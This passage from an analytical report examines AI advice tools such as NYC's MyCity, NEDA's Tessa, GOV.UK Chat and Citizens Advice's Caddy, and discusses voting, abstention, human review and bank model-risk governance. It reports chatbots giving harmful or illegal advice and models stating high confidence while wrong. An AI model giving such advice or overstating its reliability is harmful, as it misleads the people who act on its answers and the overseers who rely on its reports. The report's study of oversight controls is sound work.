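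Adding up harms in pounds treats recoverable losses the same as irrecoverable ones. A charity can compensate a client who overpaid a creditor by £2,000, but it cannot give back a home after an eviction or undo a relapse. An organisation may decide that no saving elsewhere justifies certain harms, and not use the tool for questions that could lead to them, even if it performs well on average.

The calculation also depends on someone finding the errors. MyCity users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The city's technology office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, treating everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The comptroller preferred 71%, the negative share of the ratings, but dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating. Neither figure is an error rate, and users who believed a wrong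 answer had no reason to complain.

NEDA was in a similar position. According to The Washington Times (2023), NEDA said more than 2,500 people had used Tessa before it saw the chatbot give advice about weight loss and calorie limits. Michigan Public found that NEDA had passed on an earlier complaint in October 2022, about Tessa urging a user to choose "healthy" snacks. The advice that led to Tessa's withdrawal came to light because Maxwell knew the field well enough to recognise it as dangerous.

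An average also does not measure whether people are treated equally, so it leaves out the unfairness when a system like the hypothetical Birch gives two neighbours opposite advice about identical letters.

### Whether people are more consistent

A common reply is that people are inconsistent too, and the evidence for this is strong. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) compared US federal judges with similar caseloads and found that in 1986–87 the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. This probably understates the differences in individual cases, because two judges with the same average can still disagree about a particular defendant.

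In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombian asylum applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. The median difference between two underwriters' premiums was 55% of their average, whereas the company's executives had expected about 10%.

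These figures measure disagreement between people, so their closest equivalent is disagreement between models. A model that answers the same prompt differently each time is more like one person deciding the same case differently on two occasions. That inconsistency is harder to measure in people, because a judge may remember the case, whereas a tester can send a model the same prompt a thousand times in separate sessions.

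The distinction matters little to a client, though. Someone who phones a helpline gets whichever adviser is free, which is as much a matter of luck as a model's random draws. An organisation should therefore test its helpline and its tool on the same cases, and compare the chance that two calls produce different advice with the chance that two runs do.

The researcher behind the 1,000-run legal study argues in National Law Review that human inconsistency tends to follow patterns with physical and psychological causes, such as fatigue, while a model's is random noise with no discernible trigger. If so, an organisation can look for the causes of human variation and correct them. Evidence from sentencing offers some support. Anderson and colleagues found that the gap between two typical judges fell to about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93, after federal guidelines took effect.

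Kahneman and colleagues give reasons to doubt such a clean division. Much of the human variation they describe comes from people's individual reactions to particular cases, which are hard to predict, and some comes from the same person judging differently on different days. Even when the cause is known, it cannot always be fixed. Researchers have linked judges' decisions to their political views, but a court cannot simply change those views.

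Variation in a model's answers has known causes, such as random sampling and batch size, which a deployer can sometimes remove. Random variation is less likely than a judge's habits to disadvantage the same group every time. However, a model's sensitivity to wording is systematic, so it could disadvantage people who write in a particular way.

Human advisers are inconsistent too, so a perfectly consistent human service is the wrong comparison for an AI tool. The tool may still be worse than the service it would replace. Human services also have ways of dealing with inconsistency, such as appeals and supervision, which an organisation may lose if it replaces the people.

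### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS) tested GOV.UK Chat on progressively larger groups. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes three internal phases, in which colleagues tried to break the system, followed by a test with a dozen users and a live pilot for 1,000 invited people. In two later pilots, more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Measured accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%.

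In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that it judged each version of the assistant on six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and consistent answers. Where guidance is limited, GDS prefers a partial answer or none to a misleading one. As a result, some people with ambiguous questions got no answer in the web pilot, so GDS had the assistant ask clarifying questions. The assistant then answered 88% of the questions within its scope. GDS also accepted an average wait of 10.7 seconds because the more accurate models were slower.

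After the soft launch in March 2026, GDS found that the assistant performed as well as in the pilot, and launched it officially on 14 May. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) relays a report in The Times that the tax expert Dan Neidle had found misleading answers. In one, the assistant said that someone with an income of £99,000 would stay eligible for tax-free childcare after a £1,000 rise, but did not mention that parents lose the benefit once their adjusted net income goes over £100,000. The answer may have been correct for this rise, but a parent who relied on it could accept a further small rise and lose the benefit.

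The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) ran its own test that month. According to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the assistant gave a full and useful answer about tax on savings interest. But it told someone giving a house to their sister that no capital gains tax would arise, although a gift generally counts as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due. It also told someone with a £33,000 pension that they would not have to repay their winter fuel payment, which would be wrong if other income took their total above the £35,000 threshold. Further down in that answer, the assistant did advise checking this.

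LITRG thought accuracy on tax was below 90% but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. A bigger problem for estimating harm is that the 90% figure does not separate trivial failures from serious ones. If the rate held for the first 15,000 public questions, up to 1,500 answers fell short of the standard. Many of these were probably incomplete rather than wrong, but the childcare and winter fuel answers were also incomplete, and what they left out could cost someone money.

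The assistant stayed in the app. GDS planned to start testing ways to offer it on the GOV.UK website later in 2026, and is working on transferring users to departments' support staff when they need help from a person.

### Caddy and Medguard

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, chose to keep an adviser between its system, Caddy, and the public. The adviser puts a client's question to Caddy, which drafts an answer from trusted sources. In the original design, a supervisor then approved, edited or rejected every draft before the adviser could use it.

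A randomised trial compared advisers who had Caddy with a control group. The trial covered six local offices and more than 1,000 calls, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. The developers' summary, *Caddy*, reports that 80% of drafts were good enough to pass on without revision and that approved answers came back in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue.

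The other 20% of drafts fell short mainly because Caddy could search only two websites, which did not cover some specialised welfare and debt cases, and because it handled vague questions badly. Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* reports that the team considered adding sources, training advisers to ask clearer questions and having Caddy ask follow-up questions.

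These results don't include how many wrong drafts the supervisors approved, which is the most important number for a reviewed tool. An 80% approval rate could mean that they caught every serious error or that they missed half of them. Advisers' confidence can't replace this measure, since a fluent wrong answer can also raise it.

The team decided to expand Caddy and keep the supervisors. In an explanation published by SCVO in March 2025, the team called review "a crucial safeguard", although it planned to automate answers that proved consistently correct. Some advisers had already asked to approve low-risk answers themselves. Caddy has since reached more than 40 offices, with over 70 on the waiting list. *Building better frontline services* now describes it as sending answers for human checks "when needed". If that means fewer checks, the trial's results no longer apply to the service clients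 receive.

The same page describes Medguard, a planned tool to help pharmacists find unsafe prescriptions. The government's AI team did not build it because limitations in the data made it unworkable, so the team studied what such a tool would need. In 277 cases reviewed by experts, the AI detected every known prescribing problem. That detection rate alone would have been very misleading to a pharmacist, because the AI also raised false alarms in 17% of patients, and it identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases.

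### MyCity

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. Journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in early 2024. It told them that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which were illegal.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had told a panel that government could not lose public trust "even one time". The city still kept the chatbot online. It corrected some answers, appeared to limit which questions the chatbot would answer, and added a warning not to treat responses as legal or professional advice. In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to general city services.

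The comptroller's auditors tested the chatbot again that year. When they asked about business waste disposal, it replied that it had no information, but when they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. Two runs are enough to show that the chatbot was inconsistent, but not how often. The city's own records give a better idea of the refusals. Of 48 questions that staff picked out as ones the chatbot should have answered, it failed to answer 23.

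The technology office maintained that accuracy was above 95% every week. The New York City Comptroller found that the office had calculated this as a share of prompts recorded. As a share of questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The auditors recommended structured testing for inaccurate and inconsistent answers. The office disagreed, saying it already did this, but the evidence it supplied was a one-page summary from 2023.

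The city dropped the chatbot because of a budget gap. A member of the new mayor's transition team had read the journalists' reports and suggested cutting it to save money. In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its ordinary website, which had been available all along.

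## Controls on the answer: repeated runs, abstention, clarifying questions and human review

An organisation that uses a language model for advice can add controls between the model and the person who acts on the answer. It can run the model several times, withhold doubtful answers, check answers against rules or documents, ask the user for missing facts, or have a qualified person review the result. Each control misses some kinds of error, and the organisation needs to know which ones before relying on that control.

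### Majority voting

In a majority vote, the system sends the same prompt several times and uses the most common conclusion. Suppose there are two possible answers and each of five independent runs is right with probability p. The majority is right if at least three runs are right:

    P(majority right) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, this comes to 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205, so the majority is right 94% of the time. If p is 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than the 40% for a single run.

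| | One run | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8: answer is right | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| p = 0.8: two users get opposite advice | 32% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| p = 0.4: answer is right | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| p = 0.4: two users get opposite advice | 48% | 43% | 26% |

Voting makes the advice steadier in both cases, because it picks the answer the model gives most often. Whether that answer is true depends on p, which the deployer doesn't know for a new question.

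Nor can p be inferred from overall accuracy. A model that is 80% accurate might be right in eight runs out of ten on every question, or always right on four-fifths of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Voting would greatly improve accuracy in the first case but would not change it in the second. Strong models can be close to the second case. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that on one law-school admission test, the strongest models made the same few errors in all five runs. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made no correct answers wrong.

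Voting can make weaker models less likely to answer some hard questions correctly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3% respectively, because the chance of a right answer increased a lot on a few questions. A deployer that checked only average accuracy would have missed the declines on most questions.

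When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote across repeated runs with less than half the votes, provided the wrong answers are scattered. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that wrong answers are less scattered when the model reasons first. He compared two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off. On one set of maths problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it, and the figure rose in all ten comparisons. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning, so voting was not clearly less useful overall.

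### Answering only when the runs agree

A system can answer only when enough runs agree, rather than always accepting the majority answer. It can pass the other cases to a person. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) separates coverage, the share of questions the system answers, from risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. A stricter rule for when to answer usually lowers both.

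Suppose a service receives 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On 800 of them, each run has a 90% chance of being right. On 150, the model is effectively guessing. On the other 50, each run has a 10% chance of being right, perhaps because the law changed after the developer trained the model.

| Rule | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one run | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Use the majority of five | 1,000 | 131 | 13% |
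| Answer if at least four agree | 837 | 74 | 8.9% |
| Answer if all five agree | 511 | 34 | 6.7% |

Requiring all five runs to agree leaves 489 questions for people to handle, although the majority vote would have been right on about 390 of them. Of the 34 wrong answers that remain, about 30 come from the 50 questions that the model usually gets wrong, where requiring agreement helps little because the runs give the same wrong answer.

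Such agreed mistakes can be common on difficult material. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was wrong in 48% of the hard science entries where at least 80% of runs agreed. The figure is approximate because, as Althoubi points out, the data came from students on a graduate course and did not record the exact model versions.

The deployer has to choose the threshold using cases with known answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes setting a target error rate and adjusting the threshold on a separate set of cases until the system meets it. The system may miss that target if real users ask harder questions. A fair comparison between two systems also needs equal coverage, since a system can look safer by answering fewer difficult questions.

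### When a model states its confidence

Five runs cost about five times as much as one, so a deployer may prefer to ask the model how confident it is. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested this on the small on-device model that Apple makes available to app developers. On factual questions, the model's average stated confidence was 98.8 out of 100, yet 67.9% of its answers were both confident and wrong. The chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.47, no better than guessing.

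The text of the answers gave almost no other clue. A classifier that used 15 visible features, including length and hedging words, scored 0.55 on the same scale. Response length was somewhat informative on maths problems (0.68) but not on factual questions (0.51). Only agreement across five runs worked on both, scoring 0.79 on maths problems and 0.75 on factual questions.

The researchers then made the system abstain when the runs disagreed. On 76 questions with a false premise, such as one about something that doesn't exist, the rate of confident inventions fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. On 103 factual questions, accuracy among the answers given rose from 42.7% (44 right, 59 wrong) to 82.8% (24 right, 5 wrong), but the system abstained on the other 74.

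Apple's model is much smaller than those behind most advice services, and larger models vary in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined answers given with a confidence of at least 90. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an average stated confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time. The stated confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its actual accuracy unless the relevant evidence was buried. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that stated confidence was uninformative or misleading for five of six leading models, though the task, guessing an author's age, was unusual.

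A model's confidence can also seem reliable overall but be misleading on one kind of case. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was generally a little too cautious. But when signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials is a very small sample, but a deployer would most want a warning in ambiguous cases. On 60 cases in Indian contract law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found confident errors in 6.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI.

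Giving confident runs more weight in a vote doesn't appear to help. Althoubi tried this in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none reliably beat a plain majority.

### A model that checks its own work

A deployer can also send the answer back to the model and ask whether it is correct, but a gap in the model's knowledge that caused an error may also prevent it from detecting that error. The model may also be biased towards its own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave an answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it.

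*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examines whether ten models apply a concept the same way when they generate an answer and when they evaluate it. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then had to solve it. Some models that had answered the original question correctly failed to choose the option they had just made correct. The researchers ran 3,951 such tests across 491 concepts and found large differences between models.

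The researchers then measured how often the models repeated medical errors that physicians had confirmed. Models whose evaluations agreed more with their own generated answers repeated more of these errors, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy on medical exam questions. Their regression implies that a 0.1 rise in agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, went with about 12% higher odds of repeating an error.

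This is weak evidence about models in general because it covers only ten, and it does not establish that consistency causes errors. Within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict errors on that concept. A model that tends to approve whatever it sees would also score well on agreement while missing mistakes, and the researchers could not fully separate this tendency from consistency. Still, a deployer that chose the most self-consistent model to check its own answers could be choosing one that repeats its mistakes.

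A different model may catch errors that the first one misses, but it can also overturn correct answers. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting the corrections ("rescues") separately from the new errors ("regressions"). A check that corrects 30 answers and spoils 20 has the same net gain as one that corrects 10 and spoils none, but it gives bad advice to 20 people who would otherwise have had good advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found in 4,551 judgments on compliance tasks that elaborate accounts of how the work was done led some checking models to reject correct work.

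### Smaller questions and fixed rules

A system can divide a case into questions that are easier to check than one overall judgement. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool of this kind with the Superior Court of Los Angeles (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued when the other party doesn't respond. The tool checks whether a debt collector's request for one meets seven legal requirements.

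The tool first finds the pages relevant to each part of a requirement. GPT-4.1 picks out quotations, and ordinary software searches for them in the original file and discards any it cannot find. GPT-4.1 then uses the remaining quotations to recommend whether to mark that part as satisfied. If any part fails, a fixed rule marks the whole requirement as failed.

A reviewer can compare each recommendation with a highlighted passage, which is easier than judging a long memo. But the tool's accuracy ranged from 87% to 98% across the seven requirements, so if the errors were independent, it would get all seven right in about 59% of cases. The software confirms that a quotation exists but doesn't check whether it supports the recommendation. Lawyers and court staff also had to write and revise the requirements, which is practical for a standard court form but not for every problem a tenant might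 describe.

Fixed rules can also determine which cases the model may handle. A housing charity could send an adviser every message that mentions a court hearing. But a rule based on the word "hearing" would miss a message from a tenant who wrote "I'm in front of the judge on Monday".

Another way to divide the work is to make the model list facts, assumptions and emotional considerations separately before it decides. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested this on 26 models using student dilemmas written in Korean. Answers varied less between runs, but the study did not establish whether the decisions were better.

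### Retrieval from approved text

A system that retrieves passages from approved documents can use information newer than the model's training data and show users where an answer came from. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built one for dermatology, called CORA, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). It searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and searches again if the first results are insufficient.

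On existing exam questions, retrieval raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points for Gemma 3, the weakest model tested, and by 0.3 for GPT-5, the strongest. On cases published after the models' training, the gains were 22.7 and 3.4 points. These comparisons left out more than half the questions, because CORA had not found enough evidence to answer them. A deployer would still have to decide what to tell users who ask such questions.

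Citations need checking too. Doctors judged that only 60.6% of CORA's individual sources supported its answer. When at least one source supported the answer, it was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when none did. A supporting source is therefore evidence that the answer is right, but doesn't guarantee it. Retrieval can also miss the document that matters, and readers can't tell from the answer that it was missed.

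### Asking for missing facts

A clarifying question can correct an error that every run would repeat because the user left out information. In the finance experiment, a clarifying question removed nearly all the unwanted variation in the advice, but a deployed system has to identify the missing information itself.

Models often don't ask clarifying questions. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* assessed 139 AI replies to general messages from patients and found that 37.4% of the replies had shortcomings in information gathering. C4TBH's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* summarises a 2026 Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages, in which AI drafts often lacked relevant follow-up questions and could take doctors longer to edit than to write from scratch.

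Each question also takes the user's time, and some people will give up or guess. A deployer can reduce the burden by running the model with each likely reply and asking only if the advice would change. If a tenant's notice is invalid whether or not the tenant owes rent, the system can say so without asking about arrears. This method requires extra runs and works only for facts that the deployer or the model has identified.

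### What human reviewers catch

Planting errors in a model's advice shows whether professionals notice them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and they scored 14 points lower overall than the other half. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

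*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial. It showed 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating depends on the other models detecting the error, so it may fail when they make the same one.

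Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues had 46 doctors answer questions alone, then again after seeing CORA's answer and sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, doctors who thought a citation supported CORA gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the better-supported mistakes may also have been harder to spot.

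Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. Time pressure can make the errors worse without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed. Neither study used a language model.

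Review worked better in the Los Angeles experiment. Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students real case files and let half the students use the AI tool. Those students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than the rest, and they caught most of the tool's mistakes. But they still accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that students without the tool judged correctly. There were few serious defects, so the study gives only a rough idea of how many a court would catch.

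Evidence from ordinary work is limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which doctors' notes showed no detectable sign that they had copied the chatbot's assessments. This result does not show how the doctors responded to errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which doctors using a model did not automatically outperform the model alone.

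### How many cases one person can check

The number of cases a reviewer can check in a day is the time available divided by the time each case needs. Assume six hours of review, which leaves some of the working day for breaks and other duties:

| Task | Minutes per case | Cases in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Careful check of a debt-collection file | 14.1 | 25 |
| Diagnosis of a written medical case with a model's help | 8.7 | 41 |
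| Editing an AI-drafted clinical note | 4.5 | 80 |
| Los Angeles court's usual check of a debt-collection file | 4 | 90 |

The first and last figures come from Worledge and colleagues. The diagnosis time comes from a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and the editing time comes from *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare.

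A manager who assigns 90 debt files a day therefore allows less than a third of the time that a careful check took. This may help explain why the court granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a sample, although the researchers found defects in six that should have prevented any judgment. The AI tool saved the students about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half over all seven, which would not make up the missing time.

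Abstention can reduce the human review load. In the example of 1,000 questions, answering only when at least four of the five runs agree would leave 163 for people to review, or nearly seven days' work for one reviewer at 25 cases a day. Requiring all five to agree would leave 489, or about 20 days' work. But the reviewer would never see the wrong answers that the runs agreed on, so the deployer should also send a random sample of the agreed answers for review.

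### When review protects the user

Some errors, such as omissions, aren't visible in the draft. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can look up a cited case to see whether it exists, but can find a missing case only by repeating the research. GOV.UK Chat's childcare answer left out the £100,000 limit, and a reviewer who read only the answer could easily have approved it.

Even visible errors can go uncaught when each person relies on someone else to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing that cited non-existent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on those cases in an order that an appeal court later set aside.

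Review is an effective safeguard when the reviewer has the original facts and sources, enough time to use them, and the authority to reject the answer or contact the client. The deployer can also measure how often reviewers miss errors by mixing answers with known errors into the normal workload, without identifying them to reviewers, and removing any that reviewers approve before they reach a client. The planted errors should include omissions, since a test with only fabricated citations would overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

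Without these conditions, review mainly shifts blame to the reviewer. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists US bar guidance that lawyers should understand an AI tool's limitations before using it for clients. If a firm gives a junior lawyer 90 drafts a day and each needs 14 minutes, checking them properly would take 21 hours. If a client then loses a case because of an error, the blame falls on the lawyer whose name is on the advice, even though the firm set the workload.

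## Internal policy: who may approve a use and on what evidence

Giving each reviewer 90 drafts a day is a decision about risk, even if nobody wrote it down. An internal AI policy assigns such decisions to named people and sets out who may approve a use of AI, what evidence they need first and who can stop the use later.

Banks have the most developed template, model risk management, in which they validate, limit and monitor each model according to the harm it could do. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the main US guidance, SR 11-7, in 2011. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but an organisation can still borrow its methods.

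### One proposal, from inventory to withdrawal

Suppose a bank's collections department wants to add an assistant to the bank's app to advise customers who have fallen behind on a loan. Customers might ask whether to accept a payment plan or cash in a pension. The bank would rent the model from a developer.

The department first enters the assistant in the bank's inventory, a list of every model in use or under development. The entry records the assistant's purpose, the model and version, the data it can reach and what it must not be used for. It also names an owner, here the head of collections, who is responsible for the results. A complete inventory also shows dependencies between systems. If the mortgage team rents the same model, for example, one fault could affect both groups of customers.

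The bank's risk team then assigns a tier, which determines how much evidence the department must produce. Under SR 26-2, the tier would depend on the model's purpose and on how much of the business relies on its output. For generative AI, the OCC (2026) suggests considering the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rules-based program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

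The bank in this example might use three tiers:

| Proposed use | Possible harm | Who sees the answer first | Tier | Evidence before approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising internal meetings | Wasted time | Employee | Low | Inventory entry and data check |
| Drafting replies for advisers | Wrong advice, if the adviser misses it | Adviser | Medium | Marked sample of drafts, test with planted errors |
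| Advising customers in arrears | Loss of a home or pension | Customer | High | Independent validation with repeated runs, then a limited pilot |

People who did not build the assistant validate it. They write their own test cases and keep them secret from the builders, who could otherwise adjust the assistant's instructions until it passed those cases. They also run each case several times. For example, they might find serious errors in 1% of answers about payment plans and 11% of answers about pensions.

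A committee could then approve the assistant with limits. The assistant might answer questions about payment plans and interest, and pass anything about pensions or court letters to an adviser. The approval might cover 5,000 customers and expire after three months unless the committee renews it. The agencies expect banks to validate most models before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, they suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

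Once the assistant is running, the owner reports errors, complaints and referrals every month. Under change control, nobody alters the model, its instructions or its documents without recording the change and testing the result. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers who gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a later trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop.

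An incident might begin when a customer reports that the assistant told her to stop paying her mortgage and pay off her credit card instead. The bank would suspend the assistant's advice on that topic, save the records and search for other customers who had received the same advice. It would contact them before trying to perfect the fix, because some may be about to follow the advice.

The committee should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the assistant and where customers would then go. When a US eating-disorders charity withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, it had already closed its helpline, so it could not send users there. A bank would have the same problem if it moved all its collections advisers to other jobs during a successful pilot and later had to withdraw the assistant.

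### Where the bank template strains

Validators of a bank model first check its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and assumptions make sense for its purpose. For the credit-scoring formula described earlier, they could ask why a missed payment lowers the score by 40 points and look at the data behind that number.

Nobody can ask an equivalent question about one of a language model's billions of parameters, and developers rarely share training data with customers. The agencies accept that examining a model's theory is not always practical, and mention interpretability measures and comparison with other models as alternatives. The bank can still examine the parts it controls, including the instructions, the approved documents, the rules for passing a customer to an adviser and the reasons for choosing this model over another. Validation then covers the design of the whole assistant,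 including a model that the bank has tested but cannot fully explain.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what later happened. If a credit model predicted that 5% of a group of borrowers would default and 9% did, the bank knows the model was wrong and by how much. Advice seldom produces such a clear result. A customer who accepts a payment plan and is still in arrears a year later may have received good advice and then lost her job. Two plans may also have been equally sensible.

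The bank can have experts mark the answers instead. The experts need a written standard that separates acceptable differences from errors, such as a list of facts that every answer about payment plans must include. The bank could also follow up with a sample of customers to see what they did. Neither method measures accuracy as directly as a record of defaults.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. A credit model's formula normally stays the same until the bank changes it, but the developer of a rented language model may also change the service. If complaints rise, the bank would not know whether its customers' problems or the model had changed. It can tell the two apart by sending the same test questions every day, since a lasting change in those answers cannot come from the customers.

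Effective challenge is critical analysis by people who can get the model changed. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say these people need enough expertise to find the faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to have an effect. The expertise requirement is harder to meet for a language model that gives debt advice, because the challengers need to understand both debt and how such models fail. A statistician might not notice that an answer left out a customer's right to a pause in payments.

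Software can help the challengers, but it too should have some independence from the system it checks. In the study by Bosch and colleagues, a telecoms architect wanted separate AI systems to generate code and the guardrails that check it, for the same reason that programmers should not write the only tests of their own work. Separate systems may still make the same errors, so human experts are also needed.

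The principles in SR 26-2 still apply when a vendor keeps its code, data and methods secret. The bank should understand the product as far as it can, monitor it, and document any changes the bank makes for its own business. A bank can do all this with a vendor's language model and still know much less about it than about its own credit formula. The contract therefore has to give the bank some of the control it lacks, for instance by requiring the developer to give notice before changing or retiring a model.

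### SR 26-2 and generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks) in a footnote that describes both as "novel and rapidly evolving". According to the footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover.

Generative AI would have fit the guidance's definition of a model poorly anyway. The definition covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates", while an assistant usually answers a customer in text. It also excludes fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. A bank could therefore find that the guidance covers its credit score but not its old advice questionnaire or its new chatbot.

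The guidance is also gentler than the one it replaced. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison, lists several specific expectations that the agencies dropped:

- a review of each model at least once a year;
- yearly approval of the bank's model policies by its board or the board's delegates;
- contingency plans in case a vendor's product becomes unavailable.

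The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

A yearly review would have been too slow for a language model that its developer may replace within months. The loss of the contingency plan matters more to organisations looking for an example to follow, because an organisation that rents its only advice model depends on its supplier to keep it available.

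In April the agencies also promised a request for information "in the near future". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, describes the request as covering model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a note by the consultancy CRA.

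On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. A recent executive order uses "super intelligence" to mean what most people call AI. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. Much like the invented proposal, it starts with a defined purpose, then moves through risk classification and controls to testing and independent challenge. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards for banks.

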